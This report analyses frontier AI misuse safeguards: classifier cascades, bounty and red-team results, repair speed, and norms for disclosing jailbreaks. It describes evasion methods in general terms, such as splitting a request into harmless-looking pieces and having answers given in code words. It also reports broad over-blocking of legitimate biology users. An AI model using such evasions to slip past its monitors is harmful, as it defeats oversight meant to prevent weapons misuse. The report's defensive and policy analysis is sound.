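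Attackers then found that each classifier checked only half of the exchange. Some got a request past the request classifier by hiding it in pieces inside harmless material. Others got the model to answer in code words that looked innocent unless read alongside the request. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that these disguises made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

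Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front to screen all traffic, and only about 10% went on to the larger one.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the protected model has already computed. For one open-weight model, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a fragment of text), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

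Training a probe to work in real time is awkward. The training data labels a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token, before the rest of the answer exists. If the training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to treat the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as suspicious. Anthropic therefore gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. When the averaged score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

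final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious bypass if the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary requests refused |
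|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% with the original paper's 0.38%, but its later build of the 2025 design already refused only 0.073%. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

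The evidence that the final version is the hardest to break is weak. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous version's rate they would have found between one and two. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break than the old one, with eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. Even this comparison is rough, because the protected models, some of the questions and the payment rules also changed.

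Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none got all eight answers from it with half the detail the unprotected model gave. But a bounty shows only what its participants could do. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the previous version, which used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but outside experts found some after substantial effort with automated tools.

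Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same design, a probe followed by a larger classifier. Before its launch, bounty participants spent roughly 1,000 hours, mostly attacking a different model with similar safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private contest on Fable received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker could. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

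### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the share of attacks that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In practice, a disguise that fools one layer often fools the next. If an attack that passes one layer has a 50% chance of passing each of the others, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, 25 times as high. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would reduce it only to 1.25%, and halving the first layer's misses would achieve the same reduction.

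OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that misses can overlap even more than this. On its difficult test set, the monitoring system flagged 87.7% of the biology examples when checking the request and 89.7% when checking the answer. If the misses were unrelated, both checks would miss about 1.3% of the examples. They actually missed 5.2%, assuming that OpenAI's overall figure counts an example as flagged if either check flagged it. The request check therefore missed about half of the examples that the answer check missed, much as in the hypothetical case.

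In cybersecurity, the request check flagged 74.9% of examples and the answer check 79.8%, but together they flagged only 80.6%. The request check also missed about 96% of the examples that the answer check missed, so adding it gave little extra protection. This is unsurprising because the same monitor ran both checks, and a monitor that misunderstands a hacking technique in a request will probably misunderstand it in the answer too.

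A developer can reduce the overlap by building layers in different ways. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from GPT-5.6's refusals of dangerous biology requests, so that a gap in one set of training examples is less likely to appear in the other. Anthropic found that a probe reading the model's activations and a classifier reading text agreed less about which jailbreak attempts looked harmful than two text classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This is good evidence that the activations provide useful information that the text classifiers miss.

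It also matters how a developer connects the checks. If either of two checks can block a request, an attacker has to get past both. But Anthropic's larger classifier examines only the exchanges that its probe flags, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. OpenAI's two-step monitor works the same way, with a slower model that examines only what a fast topic classifier sends it. Such a pair saves computing and reduces false alarms, but it shouldn't count as two layers. Both companies partly compensate by having the first check send on far more traffic than they expect to block.

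Attackers adapt faster when they know which check stopped them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) argue in *STACK* that a system is easier to defeat if it reveals which layer refused a request.

### The cost to ordinary users

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 95 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests will be harmful. A company that closed an account after every flag would punish more than 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

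A second check can remove most of these errors. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, it leaves about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. Human reviewers could realistically examine 190 conversations, but probably not 10,000. However, the system now misses about 10 harmful requests instead of five, because either check can miss them.

False alarms also affect some users more than others, because the harmless requests that look dangerous come mostly from people such as biologists, doctors and security engineers. An average false alarm rate of 0.1%, or one block per 1,000 requests, would be a minor nuisance if spread evenly, but these users are blocked more often than that. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models, and the company accepts that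 this creates friction for legitimate users.

Biology users of Fable 5 were affected most. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months while staff refined the classifier. Staff then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, so the company later considered most of what it had blocked at launch safe to answer. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

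A developer's count of false alarms can leave out many of the harmless requests that its safeguards block. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, yet fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. It therefore doesn't count harmless requests inside the margin, although the people who send them get no answer from Fable. Users would learn more from the share of harmless requests that the model declines for any reason, with separate figures for the professions most affected.

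### Repairing a breach

Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The company reproduces the attack, trains a classifier on it and tests the result. It is harder to stop the next version of the attack as well as the reported one.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well fixes carry over. It tested six published families of jailbreak on three older models, including GPT-4o, and let each defence learn from as few as one successful example per family. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations for each family, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence was a request classifier retrained on these imitations and on harmless requests.

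After training on one example per family, that classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For variants it had not been trained on, such as the same trick with a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. If the original attacks and the variants had succeeded equally often beforehand, the variants would now succeed about 16 times as often as the originals. Text-matching rules also stopped the original attacks quickly, but they were much less effective against variants. Writing more imitations greatly improved the defence, which is encouraging because a developer can do that cheaply.

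These results probably overstate how well such a defence would work against real attackers. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody searched the retrained classifier for weak points. They also assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which a careful attacker would try to prevent. UK AISI's repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 were a harder test, and its testers kept finding universal jailbreaks.

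An outside test of Fable 5's safeguards shows how attackers can adapt a technique after an update. Trajectory Labs had found a way to make Opus 4.8, protected by an early version of those safeguards, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The technique did not carry over directly to the launch version, but the testers got it working again after five days.

That makes repair time an important measure of a defence. Suppose an attacker needs five days to adapt to each fix and starts again immediately. If the developer takes 15 days to fix each new technique, the attacker has a working one 75% of the time. If the developer takes one day, the figure is about 17%. A developer that can't make its safeguards much harder to break can still greatly reduce the time they stay broken by repairing them faster.

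Repair time should be measured from when someone first uses the technique, or at least from when the developer receives a report. A published figure that left out detection and confirmation could look excellent even if attackers had used the technique for weeks. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the time to confirmation.

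A developer rushing to fix a jailbreak may also be tempted to block too much, and Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. Developers should therefore publish the change in false alarms along with the repair time. They should also retry old attacks after every later update, because retraining a classifier for one purpose can weaken it for another.

### Judging the whole system

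Testing each layer separately isn't enough to judge a whole product, partly because some attacks get past more than one layer. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

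AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces one proposal, which the institute sets out in full in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Under this proposal, a developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, then describes the safeguards it will use. It gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan together are good enough. Stating the requirement first keeps a developer from running the tests and then declaring whatever they show to be adequate.

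Anthropic's requirement for Fable 5 was that its cyber classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's testers got past them for single exchanges within hours, but could not reliably get the model through a long attack in the time they had. A usable requirement has to specify what counts as a failure, because Fable 5's result depends on it. The safeguards failed on the first day if any harmful answer counts, but were still holding at launch, with testing unfinished, if only a universal jailbreak for long tasks does.

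A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example in which a hypothetical developer hires red-teamers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer feeds this estimate into a model of how many attackers would give up, how many would succeed and how much harm would follow. After release, the developer repeats the red-teaming and the modelling. If red-teamers start breaking the safeguards more quickly, the estimated risk rises and the developer has a reason to respond before any harm occurs.

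Such an argument is useful because critics can see which step they disagree with. The weakest step is probably the prediction of what attackers will do, because little is known about how many try and how soon they give up. Red-teamers may also be more skilled than most attackers, or have less time and patience than the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI's published reasoning about GPT-5.6 can be examined like a safety case, though it is not a full one. OpenAI argues that serious harm requires many successful steps. This argument is strong against an attacker who needs a new trick for each step, but not against one with a universal jailbreak like those UK AISI found. The case for releasing the model then depends much more on whether attackers could find such a jailbreak without the testers' inside information, and on whether OpenAI would notice the attacker's account in time. OpenAI gave its internal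 decision-makers a fuller report but has not published it, so outside readers can't tell how OpenAI answered these questions.

FAR.AI has proposed a simpler test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard. The standard lists known attacks that a model should be able to withstand with defences other developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that a model that fails lacks protection its competitors provide. A government could add such a minimum to its purchasing rules fairly quickly. The most capable models would still need a safety case, because their likely attackers won't limit themselves to known techniques.

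### When anyone can download the model

Nearly all of these layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, refusal training is the only layer in the table that comes with them, and people can remove it by retraining the model. The developer can also supply classifiers, including those on internal activity, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. Review across conversations, account enforcement and verified access disappear.

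Much of a modern defence lies outside the model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, so the extra protection for Fable's biology and cyber abilities comes entirely from the systems around it. Someone who stole the weights would have a model like Mythos 5, without that extra protection. OpenAI therefore treats preventing theft as part of its safeguards. It limits who can reach the weights, controls data leaving its systems, and runs a programme to detect insider threats.

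Publishing a model's weights also leaves the developer unable to repair copies that people have already downloaded. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, retraining a classifier there protects all users at once, including from attackers who had a working jailbreak the day before. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers and account checks, but an attacker can choose another host or run the model privately.

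For these models, the important decisions come before release. A developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. It can also remove the refusal training and measure what the model can then do, since a determined attacker will use that version.

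## Which disclosure norms from software security fit jailbreaks?

Outsiders often find a jailbreak before the developer does, and they have to decide whom to tell, what to publish and when. People who find software flaws have faced these choices for decades. Most now follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish.

### A compromise between researchers and vendors

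A researcher who privately told a software vendor about a flaw had no way to make the vendor act. Publishing everything at once forced the vendor to respond, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers before anyone had a fix. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* cites research that found neither extreme is best for society. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper call coordinated disclosure a "hard-won compromise" after a long dispute between the two sides.

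Much of the practice developed at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University describes as the world's first computer security incident response team. It has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what happens when a researcher asks for help. Staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they contact the vendor and begin planning publication 45 days after the first attempt at contact, unless they and the researcher agree on another date. Ideally, the vendor has a fix by then. A public advisory tells people how to get it, and the flaw receives a CVE number, an identifier in a shared public catalogue.

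The embargo keeps the flaw from attackers while the vendor works on a fix, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. The advisory lets customers protect themselves and see how the vendor behaved. Public credit rewards the researcher for waiting.

Some evidence suggests that this practice works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release fixes much faster. Governments have also written the practice into law. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

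### What a deadline can force

CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. The 45 days start at the first attempt to make contact, so a vendor can't postpone the deadline by not answering. If a vendor goes silent, CERT/CC thinks it is fine for the researcher to publish, but recommends sending the vendor a draft first.

People who report jailbreaks may also get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. On CERT/CC's timetable, planning for publication would have begun by mid-December at the latest.

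Forty-five days is fairly generous for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A software patch does nothing until customers install it, whereas companies that offer software as an online service can often update most customers quickly, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Anthropic announced its fix for the Amazon technique 18 days after it suspended Fable 5, though a company under less pressure might well take longer.

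Disclosure deadlines are difficult to enforce for jailbreaks. Software vendors fix flaws quickly partly because they expect the researcher to publish the details after the deadline. A researcher whose jailbreak produces instructions for a chemical weapon can't responsibly do that, so the threat to publish isn't credible. The researcher can still publish the severity of the finding, the date of the report and what the developer did about it, which would embarrass a slow developer without helping attackers much. A deadline therefore suits jailbreaks if it applies to this information and not to the prompts.

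### When the fix is only partial

An embargo on a software flaw usually ends when the vendor releases a patch. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, warned that flaws in machine learning systems would often have no complete patch. They describe a competition to protect image-recognition systems from subtly altered pictures. The winning entry reduced the system's accuracy from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. They also report that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

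Cost is less of an obstacle to repair now, because a developer can retrain a separate safety classifier instead of the model. But the repair is still partial. Software usually either contains a given flaw or doesn't, whereas Longpre and colleagues point out that a model has no clear line between its exploited and unexploited states. A jailbreak might work 60% of the time before a repair and 0.5% afterwards, and the reporter and developer could disagree about whether that counts as fixed.

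They could avoid the dispute by agreeing at the start what success rate would end the embargo, both for the original technique and for variations that the developer hasn't seen. They would also need a final date in case the developer never reaches that rate. Lohn and Hoffman add that protecting a system against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. A developer may therefore have a good reason to reject a particular repair, and an advisory should give that reason.

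Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper, who quote the statement, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

For individual reports, they have the better evidence. Peng and colleagues' experiments on rapid response largely support them. Tests by FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, also weaken Google's case, because other developers had evidently already learned to reduce at least some of the weaknesses Gemini had.

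Google is right that blocking one technique doesn't fix the underlying problem, as UK AISI showed by repeatedly finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Reports are still useful because long-term work needs examples of what goes wrong. Software researchers also disclose flaws that have no quick fix. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips whose fixes took a long time and slowed computers down.

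The number of reports is a more serious problem for Google. If thousands of people each reported a way to make a chatbot swear, promising them all a fix within 45 days would waste a lot of staff time. A minimum severity for reports would address this and still cover a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Findings without a version number

A software advisory normally lists the affected versions so that customers can check whether they have one. Users of an AI model often can't tell which version they are using, because the developer can change it or the systems around it without notice. Once the developer has fixed a flaw, outsiders may be unable to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues use Claude to show how much a report has to specify. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most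 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

A developer could change a classifier the day after receiving a jailbreak report, then truthfully say that it can't reproduce the problem. Software vendors rarely have this advantage. The same thing might happen by accident if a routine update blocked the technique.

It would help to have an independent witness run a reported jailbreak promptly and keep the logs. CERT/CC already tries to verify reports before it contacts a vendor, and this step matters more for jailbreaks because the evidence may soon disappear. With those logs, the advisory could give the range of dates when the jailbreak worked instead of a version number. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, propose an independent panel to adjudicate disputes over reported flaws, and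 that panel could use the same logs.

### One technique, several developers

CERT/CC has already handled an extreme case of a flaw that no single company was responsible for. It warned in a published notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and there was no list of the companies that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the usual approach, which is based on the vendor being the best party to fix a problem, may not suit some flaws in AI.

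A jailbreak that works on several leading models is easier to deal with, because the companies that make them are well known and the finder could write to each one in an afternoon. But companies work at different speeds. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* warns that a coordinator is almost certain either to miss an affected company or to leave some companies waiting with finished fixes while others catch up. CERT/CC notes elsewhere that the risk of a leak also grows with the number of parties and the length of the embargo.

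Security organisations have tried to make such cases more orderly. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, extended its guidelines from cases with one finder and one vendor to cases with many parties, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) goes further, proposing a formal protocol for coordinating many vendors. The protocol tracks each case through defined states so that all participants share the same account of its status.

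Fixes for jailbreaks may need less synchronisation than fixes for software flaws. When one software vendor releases a patch early, attackers can compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw, and exploit it in products that haven't been fixed. They can't do this when the fix is a classifier on a developer's own servers, because they don't have its code. Each developer could therefore install its fix as soon as it was ready, and only publication of the jailbreak would have to wait for a common date.

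That date should hold even if some developers aren't ready. If the technique also worked on an open-weight model, waiting until every copy was safe could postpone publication forever.

The greater problem is making sure every developer hears about the technique at all. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. The finder has to report the flaw to each company separately, and if they stop after the first, the others remain exposed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single embargo.

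CERT/CC is a natural candidate to coordinate jailbreak disclosure. In 2024, Householder and colleagues described lessons from coordinating disclosure of machine-learning flaws. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced that experts there would review reports sent through the FLARE-AI tool and arrange disclosure with affected developers where warranted. However, Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for attackers.

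### Reports that are dangerous to read

Software researchers often publish a working demonstration of an attack after the vendor has released a fix. The demonstration becomes less dangerous as more customers install the patch. The prompts in a jailbreak report also become less dangerous, at least on models that their developers repair. But repairing a model doesn't reduce the harm from answers it has already given, such as accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, so the software custom of eventually publishing everything can't apply to those answers.

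If a jailbreak produces sexual images of children, real or synthetic, the finder may break the law by keeping the evidence or even by sending it privately to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

Lohn and Hoffman recommended that people who disclose machine-learning flaws provide more working attacks. This was reasonable in 2022, because such attacks were unreliable outside the laboratory and security teams needed them to test their own systems. It is poor advice for a public report of a jailbreak today, because the prompt is the complete attack and anyone can paste it into a chat window. The developer still needs the exact prompts to test a repair.

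### Openness or secrecy

The case for publishing a jailbreak comes largely from experience with companies that, as Pliny found, ignored private warnings. A developer that would lose customers over a public jailbreak has more reason to fix it. Buyers and regulators also can't compare models if companies keep every failure confidential.

Publishing a jailbreak helps potential victims less than publishing a software flaw does. A hospital that reads about a flaw in its own servers can patch or disconnect them, but it can do nothing about a flaw in a chatbot that someone else is using to write ransomware. Businesses that have built products on the model have more options, since they can limit what it has access to or change supplier. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one. Many companies could follow similar advice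 about an AI model.

Secrecy also protects people only while nobody else finds the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) argued on an open-source security mailing list that if someone has used a publicly available language model to find a software flaw, everyone should assume that others have found it too. He therefore favours refusing an embargo and repairing the flaw in public, and cites a case where several groups reported the same issue while the first report was still under embargo. A contributor to the same discussion, posting as ROI AI (2026), disagreed, arguing that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add time pressure and help attackers.

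The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely another group is to find the same jailbreak before it ends. As a rough illustration, suppose five other groups are looking for jailbreaks of the same model, and each has an independent 1% chance per day of finding this one. The probability that at least one of them finds it during a 45-day embargo is 1 − 0.99^225, or about 90%. During a five-day embargo, it is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%.

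The chance that someone else will find the same jailbreak is a good reason to keep an embargo short, but a weaker reason to publish immediately. Anyone who reads a public report about a flaw in open-source software can help fix it. Only the developer can fix a closed model, so publishing the prompt would add attackers but no one who could fix the model. Other developers do need to know about the jailbreak, but the finder can tell them privately.

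The benefit of secrecy also depends on the model. Hiding one universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would have achieved very little, because an attacker could soon have found another by combining public techniques at random. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 that way, so a universal jailbreak of either would be worth keeping secret for longer.

### Publishing the finding without the prompt

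Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a compromise. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed.

An advisory from 0DIN (2026) shows some of what such a notice could contain. It gives a jailbreak's severity (low), the three Claude models affected and the name of the person who found it. It also shows that the process can be slow, since 0DIN dates the disclosure to 19 August 2025 and the publication to 11 August 2026, a gap of almost eight times CERT/CC's 45 days. By then Anthropic had released several newer models, so the notice came too late to help most buyers choose a model.

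A jailbreak report that leaves out the prompt can still help attackers, because even a general description can narrow their search. The original CERT guide, published by CERT/CC's parent organisation, the Software Engineering Institute (2017), has a section headed "Releasing Partial Information Can Help Adversaries". It therefore makes sense to treat each part of a finding differently.

| Part of the finding | When to publish it | Risk that remains |
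|---|---|---|
| Severity, date of the report and the developer's response | At the deadline, whether or not there is a fix | Attackers learn that a search could succeed |
| Names of the affected models | At the deadline, after warning every developer | Attackers learn which models to try |
| General type of technique | After repairs, or earlier if it is already well known | Attackers can narrow their search |
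| Exact prompts | Not while they still work on any capable model | Someone with private access may leak them |
| Harmful answers | Never | The developer's own copies may leak |

The middle course also requires readers to trust the finder. In July 2026 Pliny announced that he was withholding a technique he said worked on all the leading models. Keeping it private denied attackers a ready-made method, though perhaps not for long. Infobae reports that he runs an online community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together, so many people might find something similar.

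Announcing a jailbreak without sharing the technique gives developers nothing to fix, and nobody else can tell whether the claim is serious or exaggerated. The finder could give the technique to a body such as UK AISI, which could test it privately, alert the developers and publish only its verdict. A finder who trusts no institution could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt. This is a short code calculated from the text, and in practice nobody can work backwards from it to a long prompt. If the finder later released the prompt, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text had existed when the hash was published. That would protect the finder's claim to credit, but it wouldn't show that the jailbreak had ever worked.

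## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and who must be told?

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to report it privately may have nowhere suitable to send it. Among five large developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that pay for jailbreaks, and both focus on biological weapons. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties and direct people to feedback forms or an email address.

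### The developers' channels

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. After the June suspension, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit to it, but it pays nothing. For other jailbreaks, people can email the company under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 also allow these reports by email but give a different address.

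OpenAI (2026) also keeps its main jailbreak programme private. In July it made its biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that would get answers to all five test questions in a new conversation without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

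OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may still reward a report of a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix, but not one that only makes the model rude or gets it to repeat what a search engine would find. Neither programme specifically covers cyber jailbreaks, although GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has a team available around the clock to investigate new findings about Astra, which should speed up repairs but doesn't alone give outsiders anywhere to send a report.

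A jailbreak can earn a larger reward than most software flaws. OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its main products, and an exceptional one can earn as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

SecurityWeek reported that Google's separate reward programme for AI flaws, which started in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks. Google still encourages people to report them, so Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the feedback tools in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't describe the technique that produced it. The other option was a legal complaint form, on which Google warns that it may take no action.

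Meta accepts reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. Meta's use policy for developers lists a separate form for reporting risky answers from its Llama models. Under SpaceXAI's bounty rules, reports of any problem with its models go to a safety email address.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it covers | Who may submit, and top reward | Secrecy, and telling other developers |
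|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone; unpaid | No NDA; may tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on timing |
| Anthropic, closed programme | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants; $35,000 | NDA covers even repaired jailbreaks; telling others requires consent |
| Anthropic, email | Any | Anyone; no reward offered | No NDA; Anthropic encourages separate reports to other affected companies |
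| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants; $50,000 | NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings, with no stated exception for other developers |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Exceptional cases only | Open to applications; no set reward for jailbreaks | The launch announcement sets no rule |
| Google, product feedback | Unsafe answers, but not the technique | Any user; unpaid | No NDA to sign |
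| Meta, Llama feedback form | Risky answers from Llama | Any user; no reward offered | No NDA to sign |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any model problem | Anyone; no reward offered | No NDA to sign |

Each developer grades reports about its own models. Anthropic's closed programme uses an internal rubric, and the company alone decides which jailbreaks qualify.

Outside bounties fill part of the gap. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards from $500 to $15,000 and includes models from Google and Meta. A researcher may therefore be able to earn money by reporting a Gemini jailbreak to 0DIN, but 0DIN can't make Google fix it.

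### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

Suppose a researcher finds a technique that gets past both the cyber safeguards and the biology safeguards on Fable 5. The cyber programme allows the researcher to tell other developers about it and publish it after agreeing on a date with Anthropic. If the researcher also submits it to the closed programme for the larger reward, the NDA forbids disclosing it outside that programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after a repair. Because both agreements cover the same technique, the NDA could block the disclosures that the cyber programme allows.

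The NDA also covers the test questions, the identities of other participants, and details of the classifiers. Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. In return, they get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and clear permission to attack it.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. The timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the cyber programme on the day the government lifted the export controls, when it had a strong incentive to show that it handled such reports well. But there is also a good reason to be more careful with biology. A software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can recall instructions for making a virus more dangerous. That is a reason to keep prompts and answers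 secret, but not to forbid a researcher to mention that a repaired jailbreak existed.

It has become harder to find a bounty that covers jailbreaks for chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 bounties, which offered up to $15,000 and $25,000 respectively, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its March 2026 terms list only biological threats, and OpenAI's bounty also focuses on biology. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons might have to rely on email or a discretionary award.

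### The dispute over secrecy

In its terms, Anthropic justifies the NDA only as a way to protect the programme's confidentiality. There are some clear practical reasons for it. The company gives all participants a set of test questions, which would be less useful if they became public, and sometimes asks participants to attack classifiers it hasn't released yet. It limited an earlier version of the programme to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that NDAs address a serious risk, since attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it.

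OpenAI's early bounty rules, listed on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs with a direct fix. Google excludes them for much the same reason. OpenAI now pays for universal biology jailbreaks, which weakens the argument.

The main objection to the NDAs is that they have no end date and no clear exception for people who need to know. Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that participants who find a jailbreak affecting several companies' models can't be sure they're allowed to tell any company after the first. The NDAs could also keep them from warning a government. Outsiders can't see how often testers succeed or how quickly a developer responds, so the secrecy protects the developer's reputation as well as the public.

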